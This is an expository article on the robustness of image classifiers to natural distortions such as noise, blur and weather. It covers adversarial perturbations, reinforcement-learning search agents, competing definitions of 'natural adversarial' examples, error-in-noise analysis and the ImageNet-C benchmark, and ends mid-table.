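# Natural adversarial robustness of vision networks and the use of reinforcement learning to find distortions that make them fail

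## Image classifiers, distribution shift and reinforcement learning

Natural adversarial robustness is the ability of an image-recognition network to stay correct when someone searches for ordinary distortions that break it, such as noise, blur, poor light, dead pixels, rain or fog. Cameras, weather and transmission errors also produce these distortions, so a network that is weak against them can fail in normal use without an attacker. One way to look for such failures is to test the network on a fixed set of distorted photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a well-known set, ImageNet-C, which adds simulated noise, blur and weather to ordinary test pictures. Another way is to let an algorithm, such as a reinforcement-learning agent, choose the distortion for each picture. A reinforcement-learning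 agent is a program that learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn reward.

### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Image networks commonly take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Here, each number runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (full brightness). Image files usually hold whole numbers from 0 to 255 instead, so the smallest step a file can record is 1/255, or about 0.004, on the 0-to-1 scale.

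An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a label from a fixed set. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of the experiments in this field, has 1,000 labels. The network passes the numbers through many layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear steps, and arrives at one raw score z for each label. A last operation, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

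p(k) = exp(z(k)) / (exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(1000)))

The prediction is the label with the largest p. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes this output as a conditional distribution of the label given the image. It is natural to call the numbers probabilities, but a network that outputs 0.80 for "beagle" won't necessarily be right 80% of the time. The probabilities are useful in a search for failures because they can show that a distortion is working before the label changes. For example, a little blur might lower the probability of "beagle" from 0.80 to 0.55 without changing the label.

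### When the images change and the labels do not

Training adjusts the network's weights until the average error on a large set of labelled images is low. Whether that tells us anything about new images depends on where the new images come from. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, set this out in the standard way. The training images X and their labels Y are samples from a probability distribution P_train(X, Y), the training distribution. If later images come from the same distribution, and there were enough training samples, average error in training is a good guide to average error in use. A distribution shift breaks the first condition. The kind that concerns noise, blur and weather has the technical name covariate shift:

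P_test(X) ≠ P_train(X), while P_test(Y | X) = P_train(Y | X)

From here on, "distribution shift" means only a change in which images appear, while the correct label for any given image stays the same. Tamang and colleagues illustrate this with training photographs of a dog in front of grass and a test photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Papers define the term "semantic shift" differently. Tamang and colleagues use it for a change in the relation between image and label, whereas *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses it for a change in how often each label occurs.

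*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* points out that, in theory, a shift in the distribution of images doesn't hurt the best possible classifier if the correct labels stay the same. But training only minimizes average error on the training images, and that average hardly depends on how the network handles images that were rare or absent among them. A network can also rely on regularities that happen to hold in the training set, such as grass behind dogs.

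Whoever makes the test assumes that distorting an image doesn't change its correct label. A noisy picture of a beagle is labeled "beagle" because the clean picture was. With enough noise, neither a person nor anything else could see the beagle, so a wrong answer would provide no information about the network. Any claim about failures under distortion therefore needs some measure of how large the distortion was.

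### Adversarial perturbations

The usual measures come from work on small changes designed to make a network misclassify an image. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label. With x for the original image, r for the change and l for the wrong label, they tried to minimise the length of r, subject to the network classifying x + r as l and every value of x + r staying between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine that uses the network's gradients. This method found such changes for every network they tried. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, they showed altered photographs that look unchanged but were all classified as ostriches. Many altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training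 data, an effect known as transfer.

The added change r is an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is an adversarial example. Networks are still vulnerable to such perturbations more than a decade later, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

How can changes too small to see have such an effect? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only a linear model, one that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. Change every value by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Every change now pushes the score the same way, and if the weights have average size m the score rises by ε × m × n. With 150,528 inputs, n is large enough to make a big number out of a very small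 ε. If one instead picks the directions by coin toss, the pushes mostly cancel. For weights of equal size the typical result is then ε × m × √n, which for a picture of this size is smaller by a factor of about 388. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same trick to work, and their "fast gradient sign method" applies it in a single step:

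r = ε × sign(gradient of the network's error with respect to the image)

On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, the fast gradient sign method made one network misclassify 89.4% of test images when ε, the maximum change to each pixel, was 0.25. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

### Measuring the size of a change

Szegedy and colleagues measured r by its L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 values. Goodfellow and colleagues limited the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single value.

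L2 distances for whole photographs are hard to interpret directly. Dividing them by the square root of the number of values in the image gives the typical (root-mean-square) change per value. For an image with 150,528 values, the divisor is about 388.

| L2 distance | Change per value (0 to 1) | On the 0 to 255 scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.48 | 0.006 | 1.6 | average of the smallest searched noise |
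| 38.8 | 0.10 | 26 | whole picture darker by a tenth |
| 99.3 | 0.26 | 65 | ImageNet-C noise at its strongest setting |
| 388 | 1 | 255 | an all-black picture turned all white |

*Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) reports the figures 2.48 and 99.3 for two different kinds of noise. The smaller figure is the average, over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, of the noise at which a search first produced a wrong label. The larger is the average for deliberately heavy noise that the benchmark applies regardless of which network is being tested. Szegedy and colleagues reported their AlexNet result as a per-value change of 0.0065. When expressed the same way, the searched noise is about as small as those first adversarial perturbations, although it was measured on a different network.

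An average per value doesn't show where the change is. Darkening a whole photograph by a tenth, which a person would barely notice, has an L2 of 38.8. Blacking out a white square of 22 by 22 pixels has almost the same L2, but it can remove the object to be recognised, such as a distant road sign. L-infinity distinguishes the two cases (0.1 against 1) but doesn't measure how many values changed. In a later paper, *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025) report the same average L2 of 2.48 and an L-infinity of 0.07, more than ten times the per-value average. They attribute this to a method that concentrates on the vulnerable regions and leaves the rest alone. Neither distance measures what people notice, so both are probably best treated only as records of numerical change.

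### What the searcher can see

Computing the gradient in the formula above requires the network's weights. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this white-box access in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. With white-box access, the searcher knows the architecture, the parameters and the training data. With black-box access, the searcher can only submit images and read the output. Gray-box cases fall between these, for instance when the searcher knows the architecture but not the weights. Each submitted image is called a query, and the network under test is called the victim model.

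Black-box searches can be score-based or decision-based. A score-based search uses the class probabilities, so it can detect a drop in the probability of "beagle" from 0.80 to 0.55. A decision-based search uses only the top label, so it can't detect such a change until the label flips. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. People auditing a classifier they bought often have only black-box access, because its maker may not share the weights. Black-box attacks can take thousands of queries for a single image, so researchers in this area compete to reduce the number of queries.

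### Reinforcement learning, with an agent that dims and blurs

An auditor with black-box access to a classifier's scores might want to know whether dimming or blurring parts of a beagle photograph can make the classifier miss the beagle. The auditor could divide the 224 by 224 pixel picture into 49 squares, each 32 pixels wide. At each step, the search darkens one square by a tenth or blurs it slightly, which gives 98 possible moves. The search stops when the label changes or the steps run out.

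This is a sequence of decisions, and reinforcement learning is a method for learning to make such sequences well. Richard Sutton's *Introduction* (1992) to an issue of the journal *Machine Learning* distinguishes it by two features: the learner is not told which actions are right and has to discover good ones by trying them, and an action may affect later rewards as well as the immediate one. Its formal framework is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, a reward function and a discount factor.

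In the example, the state consists of which squares the agent has already altered and how, the current class probabilities and the number of steps left, which is everything the agent needs for its next choice. The actions are the 98 moves. The transition rule is the image processing followed by a query to the victim model. The reward is the fall in the probability of "beagle" at that step, minus a penalty λ times the increase in L2 distance. Over a whole search, the rewards sum to the total fall in probability minus λ times the final L2 distance, because the intermediate values cancel. This total is what the auditor cares about. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means improving the policy.

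The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the return, the quantity the agent tries to make large, as

R = r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its full value. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward, which can reduce the total reward it collects.

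In the beagle example, suppose the agent has two steps left, and ignore the L2 penalty. Dimming a patch of grass behind the dog lowers the probability of "beagle" by 0.10. Blurring the muzzle or dimming the ears alone lowers it by only 0.02, because the network can recognise the dog from either feature. Once the muzzle is blurred, though, dimming the ears lowers the probability by another 0.40. An agent that looks only one step ahead dims the grass first, and its second step then lowers the probability by at most 0.02. The total fall is 0.12, compared with 0.42 for blurring the muzzle and then dimming the ears.

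A Q-value puts a number on this. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Here the grass has a Q-value of 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.119, and the muzzle 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.40. The general rule is the Bellman equation, in which s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and one takes an average if the outcome is partly random:

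Q(s, a) = r + γ × (largest Q(s′, a′) over all a′)

An agent that had all the Q-values would not need to plan, because it could pick the action with the largest Q-value at every step.

No table could hold them, however. If each of the 49 squares can be untouched, dimmed, blurred or both, there are 4 to the power 49 conditions of the picture, or about 3 × 10²⁹, and that is for one photograph. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and gives one estimated Q-value per action as output. Mnih and colleagues trained such networks to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Their procedure carries over to the beagle almost word for word:

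1. With a small probability the agent takes a random action, and otherwise the one with the highest estimated Q-value. The random share starts at 100% and falls to 10%, so that early on the agent explores.
2. It stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state in a memory.
3. It draws a random batch of old experiences from that memory. For each it computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with its current estimates, and adjusts the network's weights to bring the left-hand side closer.

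The method sampled stored steps at random because consecutive steps are too similar to learn from in order. It used the same design for all seven games, and beat earlier approaches on six of them and a human expert on three.

### Why not search at random, or follow the gradient?

Random search needs no training and only query access to the model, but ten moves chosen from 98 options make about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered sequences, which is a lot to search. Older experiments on perturbing individual pixels give strong evidence against it. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in two small networks, while perturbations of around 0.06 found by directed search made the same networks wrong every time. Even when noise left the digits hardly readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Random choices may do less badly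 when the moves dim or blur whole squares, since these changes are much coarser than changes to individual pixels.

Following the gradient is efficient where possible, but it requires white-box access or many queries to estimate the gradient. It also optimizes the change to each pixel value separately, which produces a faint pattern that no lens or weather would create. One can take a gradient with respect to the strength of a blur, but not with respect to discrete choices, such as which square to blur or whether to blur or dim it. Deep Q-networks are designed to make discrete choices.

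Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to search for failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which covers such searches in computer-controlled physical systems, lists it beside optimisation and path planning. For images, *PatchAttack* (2020) used it to train an agent that pastes small textured patches onto pictures, and Sarkar and colleagues use it in their agent RLAB, with natural distortions and a discount factor of 0.95. Unlike a search that starts afresh for each image, a learned policy can be reused, so an agent trained on one set of images can attack new ones quickly. Training also takes queries, however, and a count of queries per attacked image leaves these out. It is also unclear how well a policy trained against one victim model works against another. The Atari agents had the same design for every game, but *Learning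 to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

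## What "natural adversarial" means

Sarkar and colleagues' agent adds noise, blur, brightness changes and dead pixels to images. They call these distortions "naturally occurring", but the agent puts them on the small patches where the classifier is most sensitive, which no camera does. Whether the altered pictures count as natural depends on the definition, and researchers have used "natural adversarial" and similar phrases for at least four kinds of image.

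### Four kinds of image

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, use the phrase for photographs that nobody has altered. They collected their test set, ImageNet-A, by downloading pictures and keeping those that a common classifier got wrong. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, write this kind of image as a set. With f(x) for the classifier's label, O(x) for the label a perfect human observer would give, and N for the set of natural images, it is

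{ x in N : f(x) ≠ O(x) }

By this definition, every mistake a network makes on an ordinary photograph is a natural adversarial example, whether or not anyone searched for it. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) used a narrower definition, which also requires that some imperceptible change to the photograph would correct the network's label.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, use the phrase for pictures made by a program. Their complaint about ordinary adversarial perturbations was that a classifier is unlikely to meet them in use. They trained a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a picture resembling its training images, and an inverter I that goes from a picture back to a list. To attack an image x, they look for the list nearest to I(x) whose picture gets a different label:

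x* = G(z*), where z* minimises ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

The search tries 5,000 random lists close to I(x), then widens the radius a little and tries again until the label changes. On handwritten digits, it finds changes that a person's pen might make. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made one network classify it as a 3.

The formula requires a different label, however, and a different label can be correct. In an experiment with churches and towers, the search changed some answers from "church" to "tower" by turning a tree into a tower. A classifier that answers "tower" for such a picture may well be right. A generated picture has no original to take its label from, as a distorted photograph does, so someone has to look at it to label it.

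A picture can look artificial and still have a label that people agree on. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to classify pictures from a set of 1,008, each generated to make two classifiers disagree. The pairs came from four classifiers that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). The pictures "do not necessarily look natural", but people mostly agreed on them. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8% of the time, while the four classifiers did so 48.6 to 51.3% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be near 50%, because on each picture one classifier of the pair agrees with the person and the other doesn't. A better comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They matched individual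 people 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

Generated pictures do not necessarily resemble real failures. Collins and colleagues steer an image generator towards a mixture of the right and the wrong class, such as a burger with features of a banana, and call the results natural adversarial samples. By their own definition, that is true only if the generator's output belongs in N. They also compared their pictures with ImageNet-A, using a distance between sets of images on which lower means more alike. When they attacked ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, the most effective version of their method fooled nine classifiers 68.2% of the time on average, but its pictures were at a distance of 95.9 from ImageNet-A, compared with 94.7 for ordinary, unattacked photographs. The pictures that fooled classifiers most often therefore seem no more like real failures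 than ordinary photographs are. A version that aimed at randomly chosen wrong labels came closer to ImageNet-A, at 77.3, but fooled the classifiers less often, at 56.8%.

*VENOM* (2025) also uses both meanings. It defines natural adversarial examples as the product of naturally occurring variation but then generates them, in some cases from only a text prompt. Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, report that some researchers object to this usage and would keep the name for failures that occur in the real world.

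Restricting a search to realistic images changes what it finds. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial problem in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. Adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the search was limited to images the problem could produce, 90% of these errors disappeared. The rest tended to lie near the true boundary, where people also find the images difficult.

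"Natural" can also refer to fixed simulated distortions, usually in the terms "natural robustness" or "natural perturbation". Researchers call a test set of these distortions, such as ImageNet-C, a corruption benchmark. Its makers set the strengths without reference to the model under test. Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2019), in *Noise as a Resource for Learning in Knowledge Distillation*, introduce natural robustness with the unaltered photographs of Hendrycks and colleagues, then measure it with 19 simulated distortions "as a proxy". Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, choose some details at random for each image, such as the position of a large dot that hides part of the picture. They set the strength of each distortion so that the classifier's accuracy falls by ten percentage points, which means that the strength depends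 on a model, unlike the dot's position.

In Sarkar and colleagues' agent, the position also depends on the model. A searched distortion is a natural distortion whose place, type or strength an algorithm has chosen because it makes the model fail. The algorithm need not use reinforcement learning. *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (2024), for example, uses a gradient-free optimiser. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which deals with robustness testing under the EU's AI Act, defines natural robustness as robustness to perturbations that arise spontaneously where the system is used, and adversarial robustness as robustness to intentional manipulation. Searched distortions don't fit this common division, because the search intentionally picks from a list of distortions that arise spontaneously.

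### Fog, raindrops, dead pixels and patchy noise

It helps to ask separately whether a distortion's type is natural, whether its placement is natural, and how likely the combination is to occur. The answers differ across the four cases below.

| Distortion | Natural type? | Natural placement? | Likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform fog over the whole picture | Yes | Roughly, though real fog hides distant things more | Depends on the local weather |
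| Raindrops on the lens | Yes | Yes, a drop can land anywhere | Often, in steady rain |
| Dead pixels in new places for every picture | Yes | No, a dead pixel stays where it is | Hardly ever |
| Gaussian noise only on the most sensitive patches | Yes | No, sensor noise covers the whole picture | Practically never |

A search for fog distortions has very few settings to vary. If density is the only one, the search can find the lightest fog that makes the classifier fail, and anyone with weather records can work out how often fog that dense occurs.

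A raindrop placed by an adversarial search can still be realistic, because a drop in an ordinary shower may well land in the same position by chance. Suppose a drop causes a failure if it lands on a weak spot that covers 1% of the lens. If 30 drops land at random, the chance that at least one hits the spot is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

The same calculation gives a very different answer for dead pixels. Sarkar and colleagues divide a photograph into 12,544 patches of 2 by 2 pixels. If 100 of these patches are sensitive and the attack needs five dead patches to fall among those 100, the chance of this happening by accident is about 3 in 100 billion. Moving the dead pixels for every picture makes the attack even less realistic, since a real defect appears in the same place in every photograph the camera takes. A more realistic search would use one set of dead pixels for the whole test set.

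Noise confined to the sensitive patches is the least natural of these distortions. A sensor might produce any one of the altered values, but it would also produce noise across the rest of the image. If a classifier fails on such noise, we learn that it depends heavily on a few small regions, but we learn little about how it would do in poor light.

### Average, worst and most likely

These differences are easier to handle with formulas. Let T(x, δ) be the image x after a distortion with settings δ. The settings might be the density of fog, the position and size of a raindrop, or a separate noise value for every pixel. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls a function of this sort a model of natural variation. Let q(δ) describe how likely the settings are, and let B, the budget, be the set of settings that the tester allows. With y for the correct label, the average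 error over random distortions is

E(average) = P( f(T(x, δ)) ≠ y ), with (x, y) drawn from the test images and δ from q

The worst-case error within the budget is

E(worst) = P( at least one δ in B gives f(T(x, δ)) ≠ y ), with (x, y) drawn from the test images

The most likely distortion that causes failure belongs to a single image:

δ*(x) = the δ with the largest q(δ) among those for which f(T(x, δ)) ≠ y

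A corruption benchmark estimates the average error. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, because it can miss failures. Searches that weight each failure by its likelihood look for δ*. Researchers have mostly used these searches for driving and flying systems.

One can also measure robustness for a single image by averaging over distortions. Schweimer and Scher define it as the probability that a random distortion leaves the prediction unchanged, and they compute it exactly for decision trees, which divide the input space into boxes. They point out that a benchmark score can't supply this probability because it combines results from many images. Their definition compares the new prediction with the original one, not with the correct label, so an image that the classifier always gets wrong in the same way counts as perfectly robust.

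For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, q(δ) is proportional to exp(−‖δ‖² / 2s²), which falls as ‖δ‖ grows, so the most likely failure is the one with the smallest L2 distance. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses a similar connection, for the input lists of an image generator, to justify measuring distance by L2. This seems like a good argument that searching for the smallest distortion also means searching for the most natural one.

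The argument is flawed because the single most likely noise pattern is no noise at all. In a photograph with 150,528 values and noise of standard deviation 0.1, almost every draw has an L2 length between 38.5 and 39.1. The searched noise of Sarkar and colleagues, with an average length of 2.48, has a far higher density under q than typical noise, but a camera would never produce it because far more noise patterns are long than short. How often a failure happens depends on the total probability of all the distortions that cause it, and the density at the best point can be a very misleading measure of that total.

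### From an error rate in noise to a distance

With an extra assumption, though, one can calculate the distance to the nearest failure from the total probability of failure. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a classifier whose boundary is flat, as it is for a linear model. The clean image lies at distance d from the boundary, and u is the unit vector pointing from the image straight to the boundary. They then add Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation s to every value in the image.

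Only the part of the noise that points along u can carry the image over the boundary. That part, u·δ, is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian values, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. It is therefore Gaussian as well, with standard deviation s, however many pixels the image has. The classifier makes a mistake when u·δ is larger than d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below t, the error rate is

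p = P(u·δ > d) = Φ(−d/s)

Solving for the distance gives

d = −s × Φ⁻¹(p)

If noise with s = 0.1 gives an error rate of 1%, the boundary is at distance 0.23, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures with 3,072 values each, typical noise of this strength has an L2 length of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the original picture than the errors found with random noise. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the noise has a length of 38.8, which is 167 times the distance to the boundary, still 0.23. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the photograph, alters each value by less than a sixth of the smallest step that an image file can record.

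Lowering the error rate moves the boundary surprisingly little:

| Error rate in noise with s = 0.1 | Φ⁻¹(p) | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | 0.13 |
| 1% | −2.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | −3.09 | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | −4.75 | 0.48 |

Reducing a classifier's error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles its distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues calculate that even in very strong noise, with s = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

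Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how far the formula holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified. They then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. This method takes repeated small steps along the gradient and keeps the total change within a limit. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lay close to the line the formula predicts. In one ImageNet example with s = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.25 to that boundary, and the search found a "miniature poodle" error at 0.19. These results suggest that adversarial examples are about as close as we should expect from how often the same networks fail in random noise.

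### Where the flat boundary misleads

An image has many boundaries around it, one for each wrong label, and the formula describes one at a time. For the same ImageNet photograph, a search that accepted any wrong label reached the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024.

Training can also bend a decision boundary. An adversarially trained network for MNIST digits resisted small perturbations but did worse in noise than an ordinary network. With s = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of the digits correctly, while the ordinary network classified 96.9%. When Ford and colleagues scattered black pixels over the digits instead, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. Their explanation is that the network had learned to cut off grey values at a threshold. Thresholding, which a linear model can't do, removes small changes completely but has no effect on large ones.

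The derivation assumes noise that is equally likely to point in any direction, which is a more important limit for natural distortions. Fog and loss of contrast push the image along a narrow path, so an error rate in fog doesn't give the distance to the nearest error. Robustness to noise also doesn't carry over to these distortions. Ford and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 network with noise up to s = 0.1 raised its accuracy under simulated shot noise, the kind that comes from low light, from 59.3% to 91.8%, but lowered its accuracy under the strongest loss of contrast from 85.7% to 19.4%.

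Part of the result holds without any assumption about the boundary. Suppose a classifier misclassifies a share p of the noisy copies of an image, with p below one half. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −s × Φ⁻¹(p). With p at 1% and s = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23. The bound applies only to the noisy copies, so the clean photograph could be further from an error. But it does mean that a classifier can keep errors far from noisy pictures only by making fewer errors in noise. This is hard to achieve, even with training in noise. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained in noise with s = 0.15 got 99.9% of the noisy training pictures right but only 77.5% of the noisy test pictures.

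### Many tries on one image

A tester who keeps trying random noise can make a model fail without knowing where its decision boundary is. Suppose a random draw of noise fools the model on a photograph with probability 0.02. The chance that 178 independent draws all leave the label correct is 0.98¹⁷⁸, or about 0.03, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. That is not many tries; a black-box attack called LeBA needed an average of 178.7 queries per ImageNet photograph in a comparison by Sarkar and colleagues.

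Video gives the same number of tries without an attacker. A camera that records 30 frames per second takes 178 pictures in about six seconds. If the scene hardly changes and each frame has new sensor noise, the classifier will probably be wrong at least once. But a raindrop or a dead pixel stays in place from frame to frame, so the 178 frames are then closer to a single try.

It is tempting to apply the same sum to a benchmark. If a classifier has an average error of 2% in noise, it might seem that 178 draws per image would fool it on 97% of the images. This doesn't follow. Perhaps 2% of the images always fail and the rest never do, in which case more draws change nothing. Let p(x) be the probability that a random draw fools the model on image x. After k draws, the share of images with at least one failure is

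the average over all images of 1 − (1 − p(x))ᵏ

and the average of p(x) doesn't determine this number. All three classifiers in the following table have an average error of 2%.

| How failures are spread | After 1 draw | After 10 draws | After 178 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image fails 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 97% |
| A tenth of the images fail 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 9% | 10% |
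| 2% of the images always fail, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For a given average, the share is largest when every image has the same p(x), so 97% is an upper limit. Finding the share for a real classifier requires testing the same image repeatedly. Ford and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested in noise with s = 0.1. About 40% of the test images had a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000, so failures in noise were not confined to a few images. However, an image with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of at least one failure.

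### The worst of several rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) ran an early experiment that repeatedly sampled random rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image in each direction. Their "worst-of-k" test draws k random settings for each image and keeps the one on which the model does worst. With k = 1 this measures the average error, and as k grows it approaches the worst case. They also tested all 775 combinations of a 5 × 5 grid of shifts and 31 angles, and ran a gradient search with 200 steps.

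| Test | ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 76.0% | 92.6% |
| One random rotation and shift | 63.4% | 60.9% |
| Gradient search | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 47.8% | 20.1% |
| Full grid | 31.4% | 2.8% |

On ImageNet, the average error was 37% and the worst-case error on the grid was 69%. Ten random queries were enough to raise the error about halfway from the average to the worst case.

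These figures also imply that some pictures fail at many settings while others hardly ever fail. A single random draw left about 83% of the initially correct ImageNet pictures correct (63.4 out of 76.0). If every picture had the same chance of surviving each draw, ten draws would have left 0.83¹⁰, or 16%, of them correct, and accuracy would have dropped to about 12%. It actually dropped to 47.8%. Engstrom and colleagues saw this unevenness directly on the grid, where most pictures failed at only a few points but a significant fraction failed at a fifth of the points or more.

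The gradient search did no better than a single random draw, although it had full access to the network. As the angle changes, the network's error rises and falls many times, and a search that only climbs gets stuck on a low peak. The angles that fool a classifier don't form one continuous range. Gradient methods had reliably found bad cases for pixel perturbations, so their failure here was one of the first signs that natural changes need other kinds of search. Engstrom and colleagues also checked that the classifier's errors didn't come from cutting off the edges of the picture. With a black border wide enough to keep everything in view, ImageNet accuracy on the grid was lower still, at 15.4%.

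Adversarial training against pixel perturbations raised CIFAR-10 accuracy on the grid only from 2.8% to 6.0%, and it lowered MNIST accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts worked much better and brought ImageNet accuracy on the grid to 52.8%. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) developed this kind of training further, and its networks did better than some specially designed to be unaffected by rotations and shifts. Later searches combined more types of distortion. The testing tool DeepTest had tried random pairs, and *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* optimises chains of up to six, for which trying every combination on a grid soon becomes impractical.

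## Benchmarks built from simulated weather, blur and noise

A corruption benchmark tests every network on the same distorted pictures, whereas Engstrom and colleagues tested each network on the rotations that were worst for it. Using the same pictures makes results from different laboratories comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C with this in mind, and to stop researchers from reporting only the distortions on which their own method did well.

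### Fifteen distortions at five severities

ImageNet-C starts from ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 labelled photographs that researchers keep out of training. A program applies 15 distortions to each photograph.

| Family | Distortions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, a textured window, a moving camera |
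| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | precipitation, ice on the lens, haze, strong daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | lighting, resizing, file storage |

Each of the 15 distortions comes in five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered copies. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (Orhan and Lake, 2019) gives the total as 15 × 5 × 50,000 = 3.75 million images. The benchmark's makers chose a setting for each severity, such as the amount of noise, and the results range from barely visible distortion to nearly unrecognisable images. Where possible, the program also varies the distortion between photographs, for example by giving each its own fog pattern. It saves all the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the "Gaussian noise" images have slight compression damage.

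Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 distortions, because a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supply four others for tuning a method: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. They also made smaller companion datasets. The best known is CIFAR-10-C, which distorts CIFAR-10 images in the same way and takes much less compute to run.

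An average over ImageNet-C doesn't account for how likely each distortion is. It gives frost the same weight as motion blur, and the strongest fog the same weight as the lightest, although hardly any camera records them equally often.

### Mean corruption error

The usual score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let E(s, c) be a network's error rate on distortion c at severity s, and let A(s, c) be AlexNet's error rate. The corruption error for one distortion is

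CE(c) = (E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)) / (A(1, c) + … + A(5, c))

and the mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. A lower score is better, and AlexNet gets 100% by definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some distortions are much harder than others. Fog often hides the object, for instance, and a change in brightness rarely does.

ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80% for Gaussian noise and 57% for brightness. To see what these figures mean, suppose AlexNet had the following error rates at the five severities (invented for this example).

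| | Gaussian noise | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
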